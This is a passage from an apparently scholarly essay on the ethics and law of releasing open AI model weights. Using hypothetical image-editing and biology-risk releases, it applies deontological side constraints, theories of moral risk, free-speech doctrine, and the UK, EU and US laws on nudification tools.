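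### Side constraints and the separateness of persons

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such limits, which he called side constraints, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people have rights which nobody may violate, even to bring about the best result for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that these rights do not depend on any law or contract. They are also negative, meaning that they forbid others to kill, assault or enslave you but do not entitle you to receive anything.

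Nozick's reason is that each person has only one life, so sacrificing one person for the rest simply uses that person. Philosophers call the fact that people lead different lives the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly put up with pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because she gets the benefit herself. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, reason in the same way about society and conclude that some people should bear costs if others gain more. Nozick replied that society is not a single person who both bears the costs and gets the benefits. In Release A, users of the open weights save an average of $200 a year, but none of that money compensates a woman whose colleague has used the model to make fake nude images of her.

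The argument has gaps. A utilitarian doesn't have to believe that society is a large person. She can hold that it is rational to reduce suffering whoever bears it, and that the visit to the dentist is just a case involving only one person. Even if gains to one person cannot cancel losses to another, Nozick still has to show that imposing the loss wrongs someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds his case for that suggestive but not compelling. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". That seems right. The separateness of persons is a good reason to consider each victim's complaint on its own, but a weaker reason to think that nothing could ever answer it.

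Because the rights are negative, they constrain developers and governments differently. Nobody has a right to be given a company's model weights, so a developer who keeps Release A closed violates no one's rights, although 200,000 people lose money as a result. A government that bans image generators uses force against people who want to publish or modify them, and Nozick would ask whether that violates those people's rights. The liberty to run and modify a model may therefore be a limit on what a legislature does but only a weight in a developer's decision. People who argue about "the right to open source" often miss this difference.

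Nozick also considered whether people may cross someone's boundaries if they compensate that person. In one chapter he allowed this, but required the person's consent when full compensation is impossible or very difficult. Intimate imagery looks like such a case. Dividing all of Release A's $40 million in savings among the victims would give each $20,000, but no payment can retrieve the copies. Elsewhere in the book he was stricter, writing that a system of crossing boundaries and then paying treats people as means. Compensation can restore a person's welfare without undoing the wrong of having used her.

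### Why not commit one violation to prevent several?

A side constraint forbids a violation even when it would prevent several others, which seems strange if violations are so bad. For example, it forbids a sheriff from killing one innocent person even if that is the only way to save several others. Critics call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong however good their results.

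A mild version of the problem arises in AI safety research. A team testing a filter meant to stop image editors from undressing people could learn most by running it on photographs of real women who had not agreed to this, and a better filter would protect many others. But using the photographs without consent would cross a limit. Bouchaud and Semenzin respected that limit by testing image editors on an AI-generated person, though real photographs might have taught them a little more.

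Nozick answered that rights are constraints on what each of us may do, not goals. If the goal were to minimize killings, the sheriff should kill. Pomona College's notes on Nozick point out that the constraint forbids the sheriff to kill but does not require him to prevent killings by others, so he does not face two conflicting duties. Nozick added that if we could use a person whenever this prevented enough violations elsewhere, no one would be inviolable, including the people we had rescued. The paradox also assumes two things he had rejected: that acts are wrong because of their bad results, and that bad results to different people add up. His reply is consistent, but it will mostly satisfy people who already doubt those assumptions.

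Other deontologists appeal to reasons that belong to a particular person. A parent has a reason to look after her own child that a stranger does not share, and each of us may likewise have a special reason not to do wrong ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* reports a common complaint about this view, that it is narcissistic to keep oneself innocent while the world gets worse. A rival version starts from the victim's right not to have her body, labour or talents used without her consent. This version suits intimate imagery better, since the woman in the picture is complaining about what happened to her rather than about the developer's moral purity.

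### Does publishing weights violate a right or only help others to do so?

The developer of Release A doesn't make intimate images itself, but gives other people a tool they use to make them. Many deontologists think enabling a wrong is a different kind of wrong from committing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, terrorists will kill a man's family unless he drives them to a place where they can kill a policeman. On one view he may drive them, although he may not kill the policeman himself even to save his family. Enabling still needs good enough consequences to justify it. So if the developer merely enables abuse, the harm to the victims must be weighed against the benefits of the release, whereas those benefits could not justify violating the victims' rights.

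Critics reply that the difference is morally insignificant. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* makes an objection of this type, and the woman whose colleague undressed her has suffered the same injury however we describe the developer's part. But the distinction is about who has to answer for the injury and on what terms. Without it, anyone who could have prevented a wrong and didn't, including camera makers and telephone companies, would count as having committed it. It is better to keep the distinction and ask what can bring a developer close to committing the wrong.

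The 2,000 victims of Release A are forecast, so the developer can't plead ignorance. According to the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, it is always wrong to intend an evil such as killing the innocent, but sometimes permissible to do something that one foresees will have bad side effects. Foreseeing a harm with certainty is different from intending it, though the philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that the two can't be distinguished. A carmaker knows that some people will die in its cars, but it plainly isn't trying to kill them. Still, a developer that foresees a harm has a duty to look for ways to prevent it.

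The person who uploads the photograph also chooses to do so and bears the main responsibility. This does much to excuse the developer of a general tool, but less to excuse one that invites the abuse or profits mainly from people who commit it. A company that moves from hosted access to open weights might also argue that it is only removing a protection it had provided. Some deontologists hold that a doctor who disconnects life support she herself connected allows a death rather than causing it. But they hold this only if the removal returns the victim to a fair starting point, and publishing the weights leaves the women in the photographs worse off than if the company had never built the model.

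Developers often add that somebody else would publish an equivalent model anyway. This lowers the marginal risk of release, so it matters a great deal when weighing harms and benefits, but much less when applying a limit. For example, someone who undresses a stranger without consent isn't excused because another person was about to do it.

The most telling consideration is how specific the tool is to the abuse. If nobody ever used Release A, a general image editor, on a person who had not agreed, it would still remove backgrounds and repair old pictures, and nearly all of its $40 million in savings would remain. Under the same condition, a model tuned to undress people in photographs would lose most of its users. Any benefits it has come through its victims, which is what the right against being used is meant to rule out.

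The seller of the undressing model cannot excuse himself by saying that he never intended to harm anyone who had not consented, and that the product works just as well on volunteers. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, rejects the same excuse from a bomber pilot who destroys a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot says that he did not specifically intend to kill innocent people, since his plan would have worked equally well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Huemer answers that the pilot meant to kill the people below and had good reason to believe that they were innocent. Even if the seller calls his model a tool for fashion designers, he likewise means it to undress whoever is in the photograph, and has good reason to believe that most of these people have not agreed.

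An ordinary name is also a poor guide to how a tool is used. In Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment, most of the requests sent to ordinary-looking image editors were sexual, so assessors should look at what the design contributes and who uses it. Files such as the add-ons that adapt an image model to one actress fall between the two clear cases. Even an add-on with no sexual label makes it easy to depict a particular woman without asking her.

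The last consideration is whether a safer design was available. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proposes Moral Dominance, the principle that if one act is less wrongful than another and otherwise just as good, only the less wrongful act is permissible. If filtering the training data for Release A had no drawbacks, publishing the unfiltered weights would be wrong however much they saved. The filter does have some drawbacks for users, so the principle doesn't strictly apply, but it comes close because the filtered weights keep 90% of the savings and all of the private use. A developer who knows this and still publishes the unfiltered version has chosen, for a small gain, a design that leads to 1,400 more people being harmed, even though it did not set out to harm them.

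### The problem of risk

A developer usually isn't sure what kind of act a release is. It may not know whether anyone will use its model to violate a person's rights, or whether its own part in this would amount to a violation. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) describes the problem this uncertainty causes for absolutists, who think that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Huemer extends the problem to every theory on which one consideration outranks any amount of another.

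A rule against any chance of violating a right would forbid nearly everything, since even a spreadsheet has some chance of helping a stalker. Forbidding only acts that are certain to violate a right would rule out almost nothing, because hardly anything is certain. The natural compromise is a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, for example, a developer must not publish a model that is more than 5% likely to violate someone's rights, whatever its benefits. Below 5%, the benefits can justify the risk.

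Suppose a company has ten models ready to release, each with an independent 4% chance of violating someone's rights. Each model is under the limit, but releasing all ten carries about a 34% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.96^10). Even two releases exceed the limit, since together they carry a chance of nearly 8%. The company may therefore release any one of the models but not two, even though releasing one does not make another more dangerous. Huemer finds this unacceptable and appeals to a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

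The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the whole series. To keep the combined risk of ten releases under 5%, each would have to stay at about 0.5%. Huemer objects with the example of criminal trials. Over millions of trials, any legal system that convicts people is practically certain to convict someone innocent, so a limit on the total risk would require abolishing the courts. If each juror instead had a personal limit, the proof needed to convict a defendant would depend on how many other trials the jurors had sat through.

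This is a strong objection for courts but a weaker one for AI releases, because a society cannot do without trials but can delay the release of the eleventh image editor. In practice, however, ten different companies might publish the ten models without any of them breaking a rule that applies to each company separately, so a limit on the total requires someone to track it across companies.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends the opposite fix, which is to judge each choice separately and never the combination. He uses a case from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. You think it permissible to shoot a murderer but not an innocent skier who doesn't know what he is doing, and the chance that each is innocent is just under your threshold. Tarsney's view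 lets you shoot both. But he admits the awkward consequence that if you could shoot them only with a single bullet, it would be forbidden, because you would face one choice instead of two. Similarly, a developer could be permitted to publish ten models separately but not as one inseparable package, which would encourage developers to split up their releases.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) offer another reply to Jackson and Smith. They argue that a threshold need not produce these dilemmas if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own chance of being shot while innocent, but not to the chance that at least one of them is innocent, because that is not a risk to anyone in particular.

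This is the most promising answer for rights, but it protects people less than one might hope. Suppose the 2,000 victims of Release A could be any of 100 million people with photographs online, all equally exposed. Each person then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a victim, and ten such releases would raise it only to about 1 in 5,000. A limit of 5% per person would allow these releases, but it would also allow one with nearly five million victims. Huemer gives the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. If the limit is 10%, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because no individual's chance of dying exceeds 10%.

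The individual version works much better when the risk is concentrated. An add-on file built to depict one actress may leave her almost certain to appear in someone's sexual images, so it exceeds any sensible limit on its own. Risks to the same person can also add up. If two releases each give her a 4% chance of this, she faces nearly 8%, and Huemer notes that the paradox then returns. In her case, it is sensible to combine the risks from all the tools that target her. Such a limit applies roughly to the tools that are specific to abuse, and leaves general ones to be weighed.

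None of this determines where the threshold should be, and any figure looks arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from a principle called stochastic dominance, under which you should reject an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. In his simplest case, a man can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house on the day of a big game. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst, and if he made no promise, the game is more fun than painting. When the chance that he promised is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, so he should paint. Below 50%, the principle rules out neither option. Tarsney concedes that this is far too lenient for serious wrongs, since no judge should punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He treats it as a minimum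 that deontologists can add to. His argument shows that a threshold need not be arbitrary, but a developer can't use it to decide whether 5% is right.

Lee-Stronach proves that the difficulty affects every rule that judges an act by its own risk, without looking at the alternatives. Such a rule cannot permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certain harm, and still treat morally equivalent acts alike. Rules that compare an act with its alternatives can avoid the problem, which is another reason to ask about safer designs. The rule "Do not publish a model when a much safer version would do nearly as well" needs no fixed probability cutoff, and following it ten times does not add up to breaking it.

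Governments have never required technologies to be free of risk or of victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that they permit technologies that are almost certain to harm some people who never agreed to the danger. It quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Release A would have difficulty meeting this condition, because nearly all of its victims would probably be women and girls, many of whom would have no use for the editor. A defender of the release would have to show how these people benefit from a system that permits it.

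### Limits that give way when enough is at stake

Many deontologists hold that a constraint applies only until enough is at stake, a view called threshold deontology. On a moderate version, it might be wrong to kill an innocent person to save ten or a hundred others, but permissible to do so to save a thousand. Even Nozick left open whether rights must hold when respecting them would result in a "catastrophic moral horror".

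A right still matters when it is overridden. In *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Vallentyne distinguishes infringing a right (crossing its boundary without permission) from violating it (doing so without conclusive justification). Lightly striking someone to save millions of lives infringes his rights without violating them, but he may still be owed an apology, and perhaps more.

Critics usually object that threshold deontology brings weighing back. If a constraint against killing yields when a thousand lives are at stake, we could treat killing as a thousand times worse than letting someone die and add up the harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests modelling such a view this way. Cook discusses a related complaint by Saul Smilansky, who objects to calling someone a deontologist if they combine deontological and consequentialist thinking. Huemer welcomes the return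 of weighing. Once a constraint has a finite weight, risk is easy to handle, because a 10% chance of breaking it counts a tenth as much as breaking it for certain.

A limit can stay absolute when a violation is certain and still permit small risks if there is a cap on how much the benefits can count. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person counts as 1,000 points of harm. Then no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. However, somebody has to choose those two numbers, and that requires a judgement about weight.

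I don't think the charge defeats the idea of a limit, if the threshold also specifies *what kind* of benefit can reach it. A legislature might decide that only preventing death or grave injury can justify a serious violation, and that savings never can, however large. (Whether many small claims can together outweigh grave ones is a separate dispute.) Some weighing remains, but the rule excludes most of the considerations that developers raise. The exact number will still be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, and it is more honest to choose one publicly than to pretend it was discovered.

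Risk makes choosing a threshold even harder. Suppose that people have a right to publish what they make, and that the state may override it only to prevent at least 1,000 deaths. Release B could cause a million deaths, which is far above the threshold, but its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which is well below it. A threshold deontologist has to say which figure counts, and should do so before looking at the case they want to win.

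### A test for Releases A and B

The following questions determine which claims are limits and which are weights. A release that fails any of the first three is ruled out unless the fourth provides an exception.

1. Would the product still be worth publishing if nobody used it to wrong anyone?
2. Is this the safest version that keeps nearly all of the lawful uses?
3. Counting similar releases together, does every particular person's chance of a serious violation stay below a limit fixed in advance?
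4. Is a release that fails needed to prevent something grave enough to override the limit, of a kind and size also fixed in advance?

Release A passes the first question because it is a general editor, whereas a model tuned for undressing people would fail. The unfiltered weights fail the second question because the filtered version is much safer and keeps nearly all of the lawful uses. A user's $200 could not justify an exception. The filtered weights pass the second question because hosted access, though safer still, ends private modification. They also pass the third, as long as the risk is widely spread and the model does not come with files for depicting particular people. Choosing between filtered weights and hosted access then requires weighing their harms and benefits.

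Release B also passes the first question. The example includes no safer version of B, but a real developer would have to look for one, perhaps by removing virology from the training data. If the danger is spread evenly over about eight billion people, each person's added chance of dying is 1 in 80 million a year, which no plausible limit on individual risk would forbid. Anyone who thinks B must stay closed however large its benefits therefore needs a different kind of limit, such as a public cap on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event from all open models combined. A cap of 1 in 1,000 would allow about ten releases like B, and someone would have to choose which releases to allow.

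## How legislators and courts weigh free speech against sexual dignity

A law that forbids publishing Release A may violate the rights of the developer or of people who would have used the model, but the women in the pictures have rights too. Courts in many countries handle such conflicts through proportionality review, which starts by identifying the right that a restriction limits. People disagree here about which right that is, especially in the United States, where it is disputed whether publishing weights is speech.

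### Are model weights speech?

The argument that computer code is speech goes back to the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused him the permission that export rules required. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court sided with him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It left open whether the same was true of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing.

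*Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decoding copy-protected DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

When the NTIA asked for comments on open weights, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a reply that cited this line of cases. They warned that courts might find that export controls on weights raise free speech issues under the US First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue.

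The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answered that weights are unlike source code. Anyone who knows a little Python can read the code for a toy model, but even a skilled engineer can't read its weights, which are a long list of numbers. He argues that people use weights to operate a machine, not to communicate with each other. Researchers do learn from examining weights, but Rozenshtein borrows a reply from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Taking apart a new padlock may be the best way to learn how it works. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, because everything carries information about itself.

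This argument is convincing for the weights file. The research groups that need Release B's weights have a strong interest in getting them, but they want them as a scientific instrument.

The closest recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on them. According to the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026), the judges accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had not shown that its files were expressive. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, since they can now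 try to prove that particular code is expressive.

Publishers of image models may find it easier to claim free speech protection than publishers of gun files, because Release A makes pictures, many of which are expression, while a gun file makes a gun. When the Third Circuit upheld New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files, it did not have to consider whether a user's expressive purpose counts in the publisher's favour. In April it refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026). In August the losing side, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected in itself or only if it shows further signs of expressiveness.

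### The publisher, the user and the private machine

Restricting the publication of model weights can limit what users say, even if publishing them is not speech. Rozenshtein accepts this, noting that a government could not ban the sale of a video game even though the game's object code is not itself protected. He thinks this argument rarely protects open weights, because most people use AI through a company's servers. That is true for ordinary requests, but the host also decides what its customers may make. An artist who paints nudes, or a satirist whose target the host would rather not offend, may need a model that no company controls.

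Some scholars deny that users have any such right. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that generative models have no intentions, so their outputs aren't speech and nobody has a speech right to receive them. This is more plausible for a chatbot's answer than for an edited picture. A person who uses Release A to put a politician's head on a donkey means something by it, just as a photographer means something by a photograph even though the camera has no intentions. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, more defensibly treat sharing weights as conduct but distinguish the weights from the outputs, in which listeners may have rights.

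Paradis (2024) argues for much stronger protection of speech in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He calls for the most demanding American test, under which a government must show that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. He starts from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which a Supreme Court majority indicated that the First Amendment protects the editorial judgment of social media companies that curate other people's posts. A developer that decides what its hosted model will produce looks somewhat like an editor. The comparison is weaker for open weights, because the developer leaves those decisions to whoever downloads them.

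The freedom to run and modify a model in private is a separate matter because it doesn't depend on communicating with anyone. Some American states have begun to consider "right to compute" laws that protect it. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives the right from the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. The Act lets state and local government restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources", including software and machine learning, only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

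The Act lists protecting people, especially minors, from deepfakes as one such interest, but the wording covers only harm by someone who knowingly distributes them. It doesn't mention the tool's developer or a man who makes fakes of a colleague and keeps them to himself. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could still accept a law aimed at either. The Act also protects owning and using a model more clearly than publishing one, so a company that wanted to post Release A would have to argue that a ban on publication restricts its users.

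New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026, but it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. NetChoice, an industry group, supported the bill and argued in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) that the rights to speak, innovate and own property are now inseparable from the right to use technology. That is a good reason to make governments justify restrictions on computing, but it doesn't follow that every restriction needs an equally strong justification. For example, banning encryption would restrict far more people's speech than banning an app that digitally undresses people in photos.

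### How proportionality review works

Proportionality review developed in German law and spread to many other countries, as well as to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court set out the version that British judges usually follow. Once someone shows that a measure limits a right, the court asks four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
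2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the measure's effects on people's rights outweigh its contribution to the aim?

Judges openly weigh one thing against another only at the last question, and a badly designed law should fail before they reach it. A ban on all image editors, for example, would fail at the third question. American courts ask similar questions about a law's aims and tailoring, but they usually have no separate final step for weighing.

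### The UK offence and the government's defence of it

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Such images look like photographs of a person in an intimate state but are not. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), wrote to Lord Davies that the clause was a ban on "nudification" tools, as the government had announced in its strategy on violence against women and girls.

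The prosecution doesn't have to prove that a developer intended the abuse, only that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say the developer made or supplied the thing for that use. The developer has a defence if it can prove it took all reasonable steps to stop people creating such images without consent. The basic offence doesn't mention consent, so someone who builds a tool for consenting adults also has to rely on this defence.

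Further defences cover the prevention and investigation of crime, the intelligence services, and the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator. None explicitly covers academic research, though a team that builds a generator to test a filter might be able to rely on the crime prevention defence. A site that stores users' files is not guilty if it didn't know that a file was a generator and removes it promptly on finding out. This does not protect a host such as Hugging Face if it ignores generators that researchers have reported to it.

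The government must consider whether its bills are compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and it publishes its reasoning. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary Memorandum* (2026), written for amendments of 23 February, has seven paragraphs on the offence. Most concern Article 6, the right to a fair trial, because the defendant has to prove the defence. The ministries consider this fair because the prosecution must still prove the rest of the case and a developer knows best what steps it took. They accept that the offence may interfere with the right to property, and possibly with Article 8, the right to private life. They argue that any interference is justified because the offence will be set out in legislation, is necessary to prevent crime, and is proportionate, since developers who took reasonable steps have a defence.

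The memorandum's justification for the offence is thin. The ministries say that the offence is necessary to prevent crime because it seeks to criminalise making and supplying generators, which is close to circular. Their case is better if the crime to be prevented is making the images, which was already an offence. The memorandum also doesn't really weigh free speech against sexual dignity. Its analysis of this offence never mentions Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, and addresses the victims' own claim to a private life only by referring to the harm that generators cause.

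A fuller review would probably still favour the offence where it is applied to tools designed for undressing people. The aim is important. A measure need only contribute to its aim, so the law is connected to it even though an anonymous developer abroad may never face a British court. Prosecuting only the people who make the pictures would be milder, but much of that abuse happens on private machines, so the police seldom learn of it, while a tool's supplier has to advertise. On the final question, the loss to expression is small because people who want such pictures of themselves, or of invented people, can still have tools that check for this, while the harm to someone undressed without consent is serious.

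It is harder to say whether the offence covers a general-purpose model such as Release A. Some people use it to generate intimate images, but that alone does not clearly make it a model "for use as" a generator of them. However, a reasonable person is supposed to consider all the circumstances, which could include forecasts of 2,000 victims or an advertisement that hints at this use. If a court found that the offence did cover Release A, a developer who had declined a filter costing its users $4 million could hardly claim to have taken "all" reasonable steps, as the defence requires.

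### The European and American laws

The EU has addressed general-purpose tools more directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven, as 81 members of the European Parliament think Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for it, according to the Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

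A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such images. It also does so if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second condition can apply to a general image editor whose maker never meant it for abuse. The lawmakers list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. They add that what a provider must do to correct misuse depends on how it distributes the system, such as through an open-source release. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

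The ban is unclear about open weights in two ways. It applies to AI *systems*, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as an interface. A developer who publishes only the weights might therefore argue that the person who builds an app around them is responsible. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, a provider is not responsible for what people do after retraining its model. Otherwise, hardly any safeguard on open weights may be adequate, because many users can remove it.

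Unlike the British ministries, the European lawmakers addressed free expression. They argue that the ban's interference with expression and the freedom to do business is justified because the ban is narrow. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, leaves consensual images alone, and requires only reasonable safeguards, not perfect results, from makers of general tools. These limits are a good response to the question about less intrusive measures. But the lawmakers only assert that the interference is proportionate overall, without saying how they compared the two sides.

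The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. For adults, the prosecution must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that its publication caused harm or was meant to. Online platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't forbid anyone to make or supply a generator, so a site could comply by deleting the pictures while still offering the model that made them for download. This approach interferes least with speech and private use, but it doesn't help a woman who never learns that the pictures exist, and it helps little if she finds out after thousands of people have copied them.

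Minnesota went further than the federal law when it enacted a ban on AI nudification on 7 May 2026. The AI company xAI sued in July, claiming the ban violated free speech. In September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, declined to put the law on hold, so the state can seek fines of $500,000 per violation while the case continues, as MPR News (2026) reported. Frank called the constitutional issues complex. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) that he also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, and that a company fearing irreparable harm would have sued sooner.

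MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) explains that Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, so the ruling does not establish that dignity outweighs speech. When a court does decide, xAI will have an argument that gun-file publishers lack, because the ban is defined by what pictures show and American judges are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content.

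### Can judges weigh rights without a common scale?

Some legal philosophers think the final step of proportionality review, in which judges balance competing interests, is impossible. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia made the point in 1988 when he compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that the image of a scale implies a neutral measurement that nobody can make. He added that the image hides the moral argument judges should be having and allows them to weigh any interest, including some that should never count against a right.

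Francisco Urbina developed the objection into a dilemma in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017). If proportionality means getting the most of everything valuable, judges need a common measure for speech and dignity, and there isn't one. If it only means reasoning morally about what is fair, they need no such measure, but the test gives them almost no legal guidance. Timothy Endicott accepts that judges sometimes have to choose between things that share no measure, but he argues that these choices need not violate the rule of law, because a community can have good reason to let a court settle such disputes.

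The best-known reply comes from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, who thinks judges need only rank each interference as light, moderate or serious. In one of his examples, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks, which Germany's Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" appeared among similar jokes about other people and harmed the officer's standing moderately at most, so it could not justify the award. The Constitutional Court let the award stand for "cripple" because that insult humiliated him seriously.

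This reasoning reaches a sensible result without measuring dignity in any unit. That fits Chang's point that options can be ranked even when the values behind them have no common unit. Scalia likened such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. His comparison is a weaker objection than it seems, because anyone can see that a very long line is more remarkable for its length than a pebble is for its weight.

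But a weaker form of Urbina's objection still holds. Ranking interferences within each right doesn't establish that a "serious" interference with a magazine's freedom matches a "serious" interference with an officer's dignity, so someone has to judge that separately. The method is reliable when the two interferences differ greatly in degree, because a small error in matching the scales would not change the answer. When both are serious, calling them "equal" may only mean that three categories are too few to tell them apart.

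### What the method implies for Release A

Suppose a legislature considers requiring developers of models like Release A to filter their training data. The filter would spare 1,400 people a year a serious wrong. It would interfere only lightly with users, since it reduces their savings by a tenth and leaves them free to run and modify the model. Prosecuting abusers after the fact would be less intrusive, but it would miss most of those who act in private. The law should pass on all four questions, even if the judges matched the two scales rather badly.

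A law that allowed only hosted access would spare another 500 people, but it would cost $21 million and end all private use and modification. The third question is already difficult, because the filter prevents 1,400 of the 1,900 cases that hosted access would prevent, or about 74%. To decide whether settling for that would "unacceptably" compromise the aim, judges have to compare the remaining 500 cases with the lost freedom, so they start weighing before they formally reach the final step. At that step, they would find a serious interference on each side. Alexy holds that in such a stalemate the constitution leaves the choice to the legislature, and a court should uphold its decision either way.

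Proportionality review tests restrictions, so victims can't directly use it to challenge a state that lets the unfiltered weights circulate. They would need to argue instead that the state has a duty to protect them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted such an argument in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), after an unknown person posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the poster, and the court held that this violated the boy's right to private life. But a state can probably meet such a duty in several ways, including by prosecuting users and making hosts remove abusive tools.

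Under current law, a developer who publishes the unfiltered weights takes the greatest legal risk. The abuse is foreseeable and needs no modification of the model, so in the EU the developer's main defence would be that bare weights are not a system. A developer who publishes the filtered weights has a much better defence, but the 600 people who would still become victims weaken it, and it depends on how courts treat fine-tuning. A host that screens requests can most easily show that its safeguards are adequate, provided it also acts on reports of misuse. In the United States, the Take It Down Act would not prevent any of the three releases.

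## Trying one measure for everything: money, deaths or well-being

Robert Alexy describes judges who use three grades of seriousness and no common unit, but economists who advise governments usually convert every harm and benefit of a policy into one unit to compare the totals. The unit is most often money, but it can also be deaths, years of healthy life or satisfaction with life. Each unit suits some of the four stakes in open weights and misrepresents others, so the choice of unit can decide the answer before anyone has debated it.

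### What people would pay to lower a risk

Economists price a harm by how much people would pay to avoid it, which they call willingness to pay. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains how this works for deaths. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, and that amount is called the "value of a statistical life".

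A value of $10 million per statistical life puts a price of $10 on a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nobody in the example has said what they would pay to save a particular child from certain death, or what they would accept to be killed, so the figure isn't the price of a person. The agency has proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life", which can remind people of a mugger demanding their money or their life, and quoting the price of the one-in-a-million chance instead.

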